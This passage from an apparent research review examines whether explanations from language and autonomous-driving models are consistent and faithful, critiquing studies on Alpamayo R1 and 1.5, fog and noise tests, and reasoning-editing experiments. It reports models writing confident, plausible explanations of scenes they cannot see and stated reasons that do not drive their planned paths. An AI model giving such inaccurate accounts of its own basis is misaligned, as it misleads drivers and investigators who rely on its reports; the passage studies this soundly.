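The same procedure can compare sentences a model writes about itself with attributions, which identify the parts of the input that influenced its output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about a passage. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected each answer. The researchers put the result into a sentence template, such as one stating that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence of the passage.

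GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point change in GPT-5-mini's exactly correct predictions after it read each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
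| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attributions can therefore be better or worse than written explanations, depending on how much of the input they show at once. Highlighting a single word was almost useless, while highlighting a whole sentence helped more than an explanation the model wrote afterwards. Having a language model rewrite the attributions more fluently reduced the gain to about 2 points.

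Step-by-step reasoning may have produced a large gain partly because it often discusses facts that help with both the first question and the follow-up. The follow-up was any other question about the passage, not a close variation of the first. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information that wasn't specific to Llama. The study used only text, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap on a scan would behave more like the highlighted word or the highlighted sentence.

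### Giving one model's reasoning to another

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) kept the question fixed, gave one model's reasoning to other models in place of their own, and checked whether the models reached the same answer. Another language model first removed any direct statement of the answer from the reasoning.

Five models answered 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time without reasoning, and up to 66% of the time with shared reasoning.

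Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. Average accuracy did not exceed 40% in any condition Pal and colleagues report, so at most 40% of pairs could have agreed on the correct value. When agreement was 66%, at least 26% of pairs must have agreed on the same wrong value. In a separate experiment, training one small model further on these calculations raised agreement among the models given its reasoning from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

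This test measures whether reasoning is clear enough to lead other models to the same answer. It varies the model rather than the input, so it can't detect when a model reasons in opposite ways about two nearly identical scans. It also can't show whether the reasoning determined the first model's answer. The 15 researchers in a survey tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement among models, but the survey covered only four sources of reasoning.

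### Comparing two explanations

The measures described so far each score a single explanation. The simplest measure that compares two explanations is exact match, which counts harmless rephrasing as a change.

Embedding similarity is less strict about wording. A language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that explanations with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

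A cruder version, which only counts words, shows how contradictory sentences can score higher than compatible ones. "The traffic light is red" and "The traffic light is green" share four of their five words, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. "The traffic light is red" and "We must wait for the signal" are compatible but share only "the", so their cosine is about 0.18.

Embeddings recognise synonyms and would narrow this gap, but they would still place two sentences about the colour of the same traffic light close together because the sentences share a topic. The driving sentences about a lead vehicle and a clear road scored high, which shows that the problem also occurs in practice. For this reason, Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared three matching rules on their driving data.

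A contradiction classifier directly tests whether two explanations contradict each other. It is a model trained on the inference task from the previous section, and it takes one explanation as the premise and the other as the hypothesis. It should label the red and green sentences as a contradiction, but not rephrasings of the same explanation. However, its input includes only the two sentences, so it can't determine whether they describe the same image.

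A large language model can judge consistency instead. It can read the inputs as well as the explanations, but its judgments need the same manual checks as they do in a search.

A model that gives the same explanation for every input gets a perfect consistency score from exact match, embedding similarity, a contradiction classifier and a language-model judge that checks only for conflict. This is true whether the explanation is specific, such as "the road is clear", or vague, such as "I am driving according to conditions".

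### Measuring the stability of scores and heatmaps

When an explanation is a heatmap or a list of feature scores, researchers can measure how far it moves when the input moves slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose altered photograph of a bull mastiff appeared earlier, used the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the original input, x′ is a nearby input, E gives the explanation as a list of numbers, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, among nearby inputs. A lower value means a more stable explanation. For images, finding the maximum requires a search, and an incomplete search will make the explanation look more stable than it is.

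The decision tree from the locality objection shows how a high ratio can mislead. Two cases differ only in one feature, which is 2.99 in the first and 3.01 in the second, so they are 0.02 apart. Suppose a faithful explanation gives all the credit to one feature in the first case and to a different feature in the second. Written as lists of numbers, the explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.41 apart. The ratio of the second distance to the first is about 71, which looks very unstable, but the explanations correctly describe a model that switches rules at 3.

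The ratio also depends on units. Recording the same feature in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply the input distance by ten and cut the ratio to about 7. A heatmap that is the same for every input gets a perfect score of 0, regardless of how the model behaves.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, propose the Explanation Stability Score. It starts from SHAP, an attribution method that gives each word a share of the credit for a prediction. To find a word's share, SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when the word joins different combinations of the other words, and takes a weighted average. The score is then:

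Explanation Stability Score = average of cosine(SHAP(x₁), SHAP(x₂)) over pairs of inputs with the same label

The researchers applied the measure to models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. A score of 1 would mean identical patterns of credit. On one test set, BERT scored 0.110, RoBERTa 0.200 and DistilBERT 0.006. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered BERT's score to 0.095, a statistically significant drop.

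Cosine similarity requires two lists of the same length whose entries correspond, but two reviews have different words and often different lengths. Sakib and colleagues don't explain how they match the entries. They pad their inputs, which hints that they compare tokens (words or parts of words) by position, the first with the first and so on. They could instead have matched identical words.

Whether words are matched by position or by identity can reverse which pair of inputs scores as more consistent. Suppose that in both "Great film" and "Wonderful movie", the first word gets a credit of 0.9 and the second gets 0.1. Matching by position gives a cosine similarity of 1, while matching by word gives 0 because the reviews share no words. If "Great film" is instead compared with "A great film", where "a" gets no credit and the other words keep theirs, matching by word gives 1, but matching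 by position gives about 0.11 because the extra word moves the others one place along. A score of 0.11 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the matching rule.

The score also penalises a model when two reviews get the same label for different but compatible reasons, as can happen with the savannah photographs with the zebra and the baobab. The synonym test has the same problem because, as described, it compares the reworded reviews with each other rather than each review with its own reworded version. The drop from 0.110 to 0.095 therefore doesn't show how much rewording a review changed its explanation.

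### Does an explanation favour the prediction over its opposite?

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, keep the input fixed and vary the answer the explanation must support. In their opening example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and then why the same review is deceptive. Both explanations cite the review's use of "a lot of positive language". A reason that fits both answers can't show why the model chose one of them, though either explanation might convince a reader who saw it alone.

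Their measure compares how likely the model is to write an explanation e for its actual answer a with how likely it is to write the same explanation for the opposite answer:

C(e) = log [ P(e given the input and a) ÷ P(e given the input and not a) ]

The probability of a whole paragraph is hard to estimate reliably, so they use Bayes' rule to calculate an equivalent quantity from the model's confidence in its answer:

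score = log(odds of the answer after reading the explanation) − log(odds before reading it)

Suppose a model gives a review an 80% chance of being truthful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it still gives 80% after reading the comment about positive language, the score is 0. If its confidence falls to 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the score is −1.39, using natural logarithms. Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent, which here would require confidence of about 97%.

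Between 62% and 86% of the explanations from three open models trained to detect fake reviews scored below zero. A negative score means that the explanation lowered the model's confidence in the answer it was supposed to support.

That range may overstate the problem. Training used reviews followed directly by labels, so inserting any text between them might make a model less confident. The logarithm also magnifies small changes near certainty. A fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% gives a score of −2.3, although the model is still nearly certain. Scoring a neutral sentence in the same position would show how much of the effect comes from the explanation's content. The researchers did test three prompt wordings, and the resulting rankings of explanations agreed moderately, with correlations between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

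The measure can also overrate an explanation. "The review is truthful because it is clearly genuine" would probably score well because it repeats the answer, even though it gives no reason. The calculation requires the model's output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

This score can reveal one source of contradictions between similar inputs, although it doesn't compare those inputs. If a model's generated explanations give positive language as a reason for either answer, the model can label one review truthful and a nearly identical one deceptive for the same stated reason.

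### Pairing harmless changes with meaningful ones

Tests that make only harmless changes to the input can't detect a model that gives the same explanation for every input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes an early test that instead inserts a reason that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation reflects that reason. On its own, this test has the opposite weakness, because a model that rewrites its explanation after every small change may pass.

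A sound test therefore includes both changes that should affect a model's explanation and changes that should not. For example, three hypothetical driving models might each be given ten scenes. The test first darkens each image slightly, which should not affect the explanation, and then adds a pedestrian to the road, which should change it.

| Model | Reason compatible after darkening | Reason mentions the added pedestrian | Combined score |
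|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "the road is clear" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Changes its reason erratically | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.42 |
| Usually tracks the scene | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |

The constant model scores highest on darkening, and the erratic one scores highest on pedestrians. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a model that gets zero on either one scores zero overall. Hase and Potts use the same formula to check that a model's reasoning mentions the influence of a planted hint when the hint changed the model's answer, and only then.

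For harmless edits, the test should count contradictions between explanations rather than changes in wording. For meaningful edits, it should check that the stated reason changed in the right way. If the edit adds a pedestrian, for example, replacing "the road is clear" with "the road is wet" doesn't account for the change. Repeated runs keep sampling randomness from being mistaken for an effect of the edit. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moved by 15 points or less.

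In medical imaging, tests that change a scan in medically meaningful ways expose models whose explanations stay consistent because they ignore the scan. In driving, a model may explain itself correctly under both meaningful and irrelevant changes to the input, yet plan its path without using the reasons it writes.

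## Do driving models give the same reason when the same scene looks slightly different?

The most direct evidence so far suggests that driving models often change their reasons when the same scene looks slightly different. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, changed its written explanation in 17% to 53% of scenes, depending on how they degraded the camera images. However, they counted any change of wording as a change of explanation, and they tested only one model. Most other driving studies compare answers or feature scores instead of reasons, and some of the models tested give consistent answers only because they barely use the images.

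### From captions to planned paths

In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues released BDD-X, one of the first large collections of driving explanations. It pairs recorded driving with human-written explanations of what the driver did. *CogDriver* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes these explanations as snapshots because each covers one moment and nothing links it to the next.

Later datasets used language models to produce more explanations in richer language. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) criticises many of them as vague (the car "should be cautious") or superficial (the weather is sunny). Some labelling methods also showed the annotator the whole clip, so an explanation could cite an event that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

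NVIDIA designed Alpamayo R1 to tie each reason to a specific driving decision. The model takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It then writes an explanation, usually one sentence long, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. Finally, it outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds, made up of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart.

The model generates the sentence before the path, but it can also plan the path directly from the images and the motion record, so the order alone doesn't show that the sentence affects the path.

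The model started as Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained on questions about the physical world. NVIDIA then trained it to predict paths and fine-tuned it on chain-of-causation examples produced by automated labelling and human annotators. Finally, NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, which included a reward for matching the reason to the action. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than with a model that only outputs a path.

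### How often the explanation changed

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving sequences. They ran each sequence with clean images and again with eight kinds of image degradation, applied to all cameras at once. The road, the traffic and the car's recent motion stayed the same. They compared the explanations and paths from the degraded images with those from the clean images.

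The table also gives the average displacement error (ADE), here the mean distance between the planned path and the path the car actually drove. It was 2.00 m with clean images.

| Degradation | Explanations changed | Paths that moved by more than "5 m" | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 16.9% | 18.1% | 2.06 m |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 2.01 m |
| Brightness raised to 160% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 2.06 m |
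| Heavy fog (visibility about 100 m) | 33.8% | 47.3% | 2.09 m |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 2.07 m |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 39.0% | 51.7% | 2.06 m |
| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 2.16 m |
| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 2.30 m |

Overall, the explanation changed in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons (34%). In one scene, the model first wrote "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead," but with degraded images it wrote "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." These explanations contradict each other if a car directly ahead needs attention, as it normally does.

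Some changes could be warranted, since a careful driver might slow down in heavy fog and give the fog as the reason. But the model's explanations showed no sign that it had detected the degradation, and they described the lane ahead as clear with the same confidence for corrupted images as for clean ones.

It is unclear how many of the 5,443 changes were contradictions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of them altered an action word or a reference to an object, and conclude that harmless rephrasing was negligible. But replacing "slow down" with "decelerate", or "lead vehicle" with "car ahead", would count as such a change without altering the meaning. They themselves describe the model as rephrasing its reasoning when the images were dark. In other cases, the explanation moved from one object to another, and both objects might have been there. Reading a few hundred pairs by hand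 would give a usable estimate.

They also checked how closely three measures of the change tracked the movement of the planned path. Exact matching had a correlation of 0.53. Embedding similarity had a correlation of −0.54, which is negative because more similar explanations went with smaller movements. Word overlap had a weaker correlation, with an absolute value of 0.45.

The first two results are practically equal, so the data don't favour either measure. None of the three measures tests for contradiction.

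### How far the path really moved

The planned path moved an average of 21.8 m from the clean-image path when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. The medians were 15.4 m and 2.2 m.

These numbers suggest a car leaving the road, but they are not ordinary distances. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define deviation as a norm over the whole path:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

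Here d₁ is the distance between the first points of the two paths, d₂ the distance between the second points, and so on. If every pair of points is the same distance d apart, the deviation is √(64d²), or 8d. A deviation of 5 m therefore corresponds to about 0.6 m per point, 21.8 m to about 2.7 m, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m.

The study's other results support this reading. The mean deviation over all comparisons is about 10 m. On average, the clean-image path is 2.0 m from the real one and the degraded-image path is about 2.1 m away. The two planned paths can therefore be at most about 4.1 m apart per point on average, so 10 m can't be a per-point distance.

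In a separate test of six image-cleaning filters, the mean deviation without any filter was 21 to 24 m, about twice the overall mean, and the paper doesn't explain why. The filters reduced the mean deviation by at most 0.7 m, which was not statistically significant.

The choice of unit affects what counts as dangerous but not the main comparison, since 21.8 m is 5.3 times 4.1 m under either reading. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any deviation above 5 m as unsafe and say it is enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. If the gap between the paths grows steadily from zero, a deviation of 5 m means they end about 1.1 m apart, which is much less than the width of a lane. The gap could also be entirely along the direction of travel, since a car at 30 m/s covers 1.1 m in about 0.04 seconds.

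A path that moves is also not necessarily worse. Darkening the images moved more than half of the paths past the threshold, yet ADE rose by only 0.05 m, which was not statistically significant. Many of the new paths must have been about as close to the real one as the old paths were. Heavy noise is more worrying because it raised ADE by 15% overall. The increase was largest in scenes with stop signals (up to 0.36 m) and scenes where the car was following another vehicle (up to 0.34 m).

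### What a fixed random seed leaves open

Because Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, they conclude that sampling variation does not contribute to their change rates.

Fixing the random seed doesn't fully rule out chance as the reason an explanation changes. Suppose that, with a clean image, the model has a 51% chance of writing "keep distance" and a 49% chance of writing "keep lane". It writes "keep distance" if the random number is below 0.51, and the seed gives 0.50. If slight noise in the image lowers the chance of "keep distance" to 49%, the same random number produces "keep lane". The study would count a changed explanation, although the probabilities have hardly moved and a new seed would have changed the sentence about half the time even with the clean image.

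The seed might also have strengthened the link between explanations and paths. The model produces the final path with a method called flow matching, which normally starts from random numbers too. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe resetting the seed before each run, but not between the sentence and the path. Without a second reset, the path could start from different random numbers when the explanation gets longer or shorter, but would start from the same ones when the explanation is unchanged. Paths would then tend to move more after a changed explanation even if the sentence had no influence on them. Whether this happened depends on details of the code that the paper doesn't give.

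A baseline would settle both questions. The researchers could run each clean image with, say, ten different seeds and measure how often the explanation changes and how far the path moves when it does. This should not need a new tool, because *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a setting that makes Alpamayo 1 output several explanations for one input, each with its own path.

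### A correlation with several possible causes

Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between explanations and paths correlational. Explanations and paths might depend on the same internal processing of the images, so degraded images could disturb both without either controlling the other.

Across the eight kinds of degradation, the average change in explanations had a correlation of 0.99 with the average movement of paths. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the averages mostly reflect how badly each degradation damaged the images, and worse damage would likely disturb any output. The correlation of 0.53 across individual comparisons is better evidence that explanations and paths change together within a scene, although it also mixes mild and severe degradation.

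Within each kind of degradation, paths moved farther when the explanation changed than when it didn't. They moved 13.5 times as far under light fog but only 2.7 times as far under the heaviest noise, mainly because paths under that noise moved 8.6 m on average even when the explanation stayed the same.

In another experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped the model from writing explanations by limiting its text to one token. ADE was 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote explanations. The benefit was small but appeared under every condition, and it was largest for lane changes. It might come from the content of the explanation or from the extra computation of writing it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that a control in which the model writes the same amount of irrelevant text would help separate the two. Editing the explanation tests its influence more directly, and *VLADriveBench*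 (2026) reports that this influence differs greatly between driving models.

### Using a changed explanation as an alarm

If explanations and paths tend to change together, a changed explanation could warn that a path is unreliable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested this by raising an alarm whenever the explanation changed and checking whether the path had moved past the 5 m threshold.

About 7,000 of the 15,968 paths had the condition the alarm was meant to detect. The alarm caught 65% of them and missed about 2,500. When it went off, it was right 83% of the time.

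That 83% is less impressive when most paths have moved anyway. The third column below gives the share of paths past the threshold, which is how often an alarm that went off at random would be right.

| Degradation | Alarms that were right | Random alarms that would be right | Moved paths caught | False alarms among other paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 81.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Noise, level 10 | 81.8% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
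| Heavy fog | 84.1% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, level 70 | 84.9% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The alarm is much more informative when the degradation is mild. Under the heaviest noise, it is only slightly more accurate than a random alarm and misses more than a third of the moved paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the model then reverts to common phrases from its training, so the explanation stays fluent and unchanged while the path deteriorates.

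The larger obstacle is that the alarm needs a clean image for comparison, and a car in fog has only the foggy one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they have not built an alarm that a car could use. They suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small classifier to predict from the explanation alone when the path will be unreliable, but they tested neither.

Another option is to compare the explanation with the path that comes with it, which requires no clean image. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this kind of check on Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the same family, using 150 annotated pairs of explanations and paths from simulated scenes. The check could catch an explanation that says the car will stop when the planned path continues. By itself, it would not catch the lead-vehicle failure if the path changed along with the explanation. For example, a model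 that no longer detects the car ahead might produce an explanation that the road is clear and a path that continues at cruising speed, and the check would find no mismatch.

### Answers that survive without the image

Alpamayo R1's explanations at least responded to changes in the images, whereas some vision-language models give much the same answers to driving questions whether or not their input shows the road.

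Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models with clean images, images corrupted in 15 ways and completely black images. The questions stayed the same and covered how other road users were moving, what might happen next and what the car should do. The researchers scored the answers against reference answers, and a language model also graded the accompanying explanations. They did not compare the explanations given for corrupted or black images with those given for the clean versions.

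GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black images. On planning questions, which required written answers, its score fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 out of 100. Xie and colleagues found that models often wrote plausible explanations of scenes they could not see.

The questions contained some clues, such as which camera had captured an object and where it appeared in the frame. A model could also do well by favouring common answers. Xie and colleagues took their questions from a dataset in which about 79% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers for their test, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

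Some models did use the images. Accuracy on the perception questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for the largest Qwen2-VL model and from 55.0% to 34.5% for LLaVA-NeXT. People also relied on what they could see, and their accuracy fell markedly when the images were corrupted, while most models' accuracy barely changed.

Some models could recognise a corrupted image but did not mention the corruption unless prompted. When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds, usually by 4 to 14 percentage points. Some answers then said the image was too damaged to judge. The lower accuracy may be preferable, since admitting uncertainty is safer than guessing, even when the guess is correct.

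Results for newer models are more mixed. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, on images with added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches. On questions from French driving-theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than about 2 percentage points. On questions about the objects in a scene, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% under glare, and Alpamayo 1.5's fell from 50.0% to 43.6% when blurred patches covered part of the view.

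A model can probably answer many of the theory questions from general driving knowledge, but it has to see the cars to count them. How much its answers change under fog therefore depends partly on what the researchers ask. Mammen and colleagues measured answers and confidence, so their results don't show whether the model's reasons stayed the same.

### Different frames and reordered options

Other studies leave the images undamaged and change how they are presented to the model. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) showed more than 25 general-purpose models short sequences of frames from driving videos. They varied the number of frames, the time between them, the resolution and the layout, then asked the same seven questions, such as whether the car was turning or accelerating.

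Accuracy was 59% with frames one second apart and 51% with frames 0.2 seconds apart. Arranging the frames in a single picture worked better than supplying them separately, and this result is more relevant to consistency because the frames contain the same information either way. Wider spacing shows more of the drive, so a different answer may be justified. The models could explain their answers, but Brusnicki and colleagues scored only the chosen letters.

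Questions about motion were especially difficult. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) asked video models to identify the car's own movement and found that they persistently favoured certain answers. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal visual features identified the movement much better, so the information was often present in the models but not reliably reflected in their answers. Such a model could give the same reason for two clips in which the car moves differently.

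An even smaller change is to reorder the options in a multiple-choice question. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the image and the question fixed and shuffled the four options over several rounds. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every round.

| Model | Correct in a single round | Correct in every round |
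|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 61.0% | 42.3% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% |

These drops may come from guessing rather than reordering. A model with a 75% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right four times in a row only about 32% of the time, even if the options stay in the same order. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to guessing and only a small part to the order of the options. Repeating the questions with the options in their original order would separate the effect of guessing from the effect of order.

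Chang and colleagues also describe models that interpret the current scene correctly and then contradict themselves when answering follow-up questions about what happens next. This is closer to the stopped-car example, but they mainly measure prediction accuracy, not the number of contradictions.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Even if one model always gave the same reason for a scene, another equally good model might give a different one. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) varied the model while keeping the scenes fixed. The title refers to the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but work differently inside.

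The models learned to identify which object had caused the car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. They worked from a simplified description of each scene, which recorded the positions, distances and relative movements of objects. One group had 100 models built from decision trees, whose performance differed by no more than 2%. The other had 32 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, each within 5% of the best.

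The explanations were lists of feature scores from SHAP or a similar attribution method, not sentences. Spieker and colleagues ranked the features by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. The average W was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. When they included only cases where the models had identified the right object, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14.

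These figures probably overstate the disagreement. Each ranking covers more than 40 features, and many of those may have had almost no influence, so their order would be close to random. Agreement on the very top features was much higher. A passenger who heard only the main reason would notice less disagreement than the full rankings show.

Spieker and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the problem as well as the models. That is plausible for some scenes, such as when a pedestrian and a rolling ball are both in the road and either is a good reason to stop. But the much lower agreement among the graph networks suggests that the type of model also matters, and the researchers suspect those networks had more capacity than the task required.

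The experiment implies that a software update could change the explanations that drivers or investigators receive, even if the manufacturer finds that the retrained driving model performs just as well.

*Robusto-2* (2026) collected 20 written answers from each vision-language model to the same driving questions. One model's repeated answers were far more similar to each other than to other models' answers. The paper measured similarity using embeddings, so it could have missed contradictions.

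### From one frame to the next

On the road, a driving model receives a stream of slightly different frames rather than the same scene with and without artificial fog, so its explanation could change several times a second. Liu and colleagues describe how a model might decide to overtake on the left, abandon the attempt when a car appears there, and then consider passing on the right when that lane briefly clears. They attribute this to models treating each moment as a separate problem, and they built a model with a memory of earlier frames.

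Their model scored 22% higher on a simulated driving test than the best earlier method they compared it with. This is evidence that the design improves driving, but the score doesn't measure how often the model's stated reason changes between frames.

As of December 2026, no driving model appears to have a published rate of contradictory explanations across consecutive frames. Measuring one would be harder than testing a model on the same image with fog added, because the scene itself changes between frames. If the explanation switches from a red light to a green one, someone has to check whether the light changed too. Researchers could start with stretches of video in which nothing relevant happens, such as a car waiting at a long red light, and count how often the stated reason reverses.

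Researchers don't appear to have tested reworded questions either. Chang and colleagues list paraphrases among the changes that a reliable driving assistant should withstand, but their reported results come from reordered options. A planner that runs on a fixed instruction has no question to reword. Alpamayo 1.5, however, can answer questions as well as plan paths, so researchers could ask it in two wordings why it stopped and compare its reasons.

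## When a driving model's stated reason changes, does the driving follow?

A driving model can give contradictory explanations of a scene and still drive consistently. The car in the opening example stayed stopped whether its explanation cited a red light or a green one. Contradictory explanations lead to contradictory driving only if the planned path depends on the explanation.

The driving may not change when the stated reason does. The fog tests didn't rule out that the camera images shape the reason and the path separately. If they do, contradictory reasons would suggest that the model's reading of the scene is unstable, but wouldn't show what the car is about to do. The path could also depend mostly on something else, such as the car's current speed, in which case the contradiction would be a fault in the explanation alone.

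Researchers separate these possibilities by changing the reason, keeping the images fixed and checking whether the path moves. In most driving models tested this way, the meaning of the reason has had little effect on the path. The main exception is Alpamayo 1.5, and the studies disagree about it.

### The decoupling hypothesis

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the written reasoning in these models is a by-product of training and that the models do not use it to plan the car's path. The researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and used it to train several versions of one vision-language model. Most versions received camera images and a short text giving the car's speed, recent movement and route. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

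| Training set-up | Planning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and text about the car's motion and route | 92.6 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 |
| Reasoning and images, but no text about the car | 54.6 |

The version that planned without seeing the road scored as well as any other. The score covers only the next three seconds, when a car mostly continues what it is already doing. Its recent motion therefore predicts its path well, and a stated reason can add little to that prediction.

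Training a model without reasoning doesn't show whether a model that writes reasoning uses it, because the reasoning may duplicate other information. Song and colleagues therefore also replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The planning score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. This test intervenes directly on a fixed model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking such an intervention. The test is limited because it gives only planning scores, not how far each path moved.

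In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement in the text and left the images unchanged. In every output they checked by hand, the reasoning still fitted the images while the path followed the false history. For example, the reasoning might support a left turn while the path turned right.

### Editing a model's own reasons

The hypothesis came mainly from models the researchers had trained themselves. Manalu and colleagues tested four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning than the Alpamayo models, and ORION answers a series of questions about the scene before it plans.

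The researchers let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back and had the model plan again from the same images. They used five edits:

| Edit | Original reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" | Nothing |
| Filler | "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" | Meaningless punctuation of the same length |
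| Swap | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" | A decision from another scene, to accelerate and keep up with the vehicle ahead |
| Mistake | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" | The same sentence with left and right exchanged |
| Negate | "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" | A statement that the path is clear and the car should continue at its current speed |

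Deleting the text or replacing it with filler tests whether the model's driving depends on having any text at all, while the other three edits test whether it depends on what the text means.

A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also fed back a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited path, original path) − ADE(paraphrased path, original path)

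ADE here measures the distance between two paths from the same model, not between a path and the real drive. For comparison, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement. AutoVLA appears twice because they ran it on two datasets, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 driving events).

| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Movement with blank cameras |
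|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to changed meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by an average of 15.7% of the camera effect, compared with 3.3% for the edits that changed the decision. Rewriting ORION's decision as its opposite had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

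Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. All three changes to the reason's meaning moved the model's path, by up to 19.5% of the camera effect, while deleting the reason moved it hardly more than a paraphrase did. The model seems to plan much the same path without a reason, but a false reason can change that path. This matters when two reasons contradict each other, because at least one of them is false.

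Alpamayo R1 responded strongly only to the mistake edit. NVIDIA describes reinforcement learning for this model, but Manalu and colleagues and *VLADriveBench* both treat the released version as not having had it. Alpamayo 1.5 did have that training, which may have tied its path more closely to its stated reason. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

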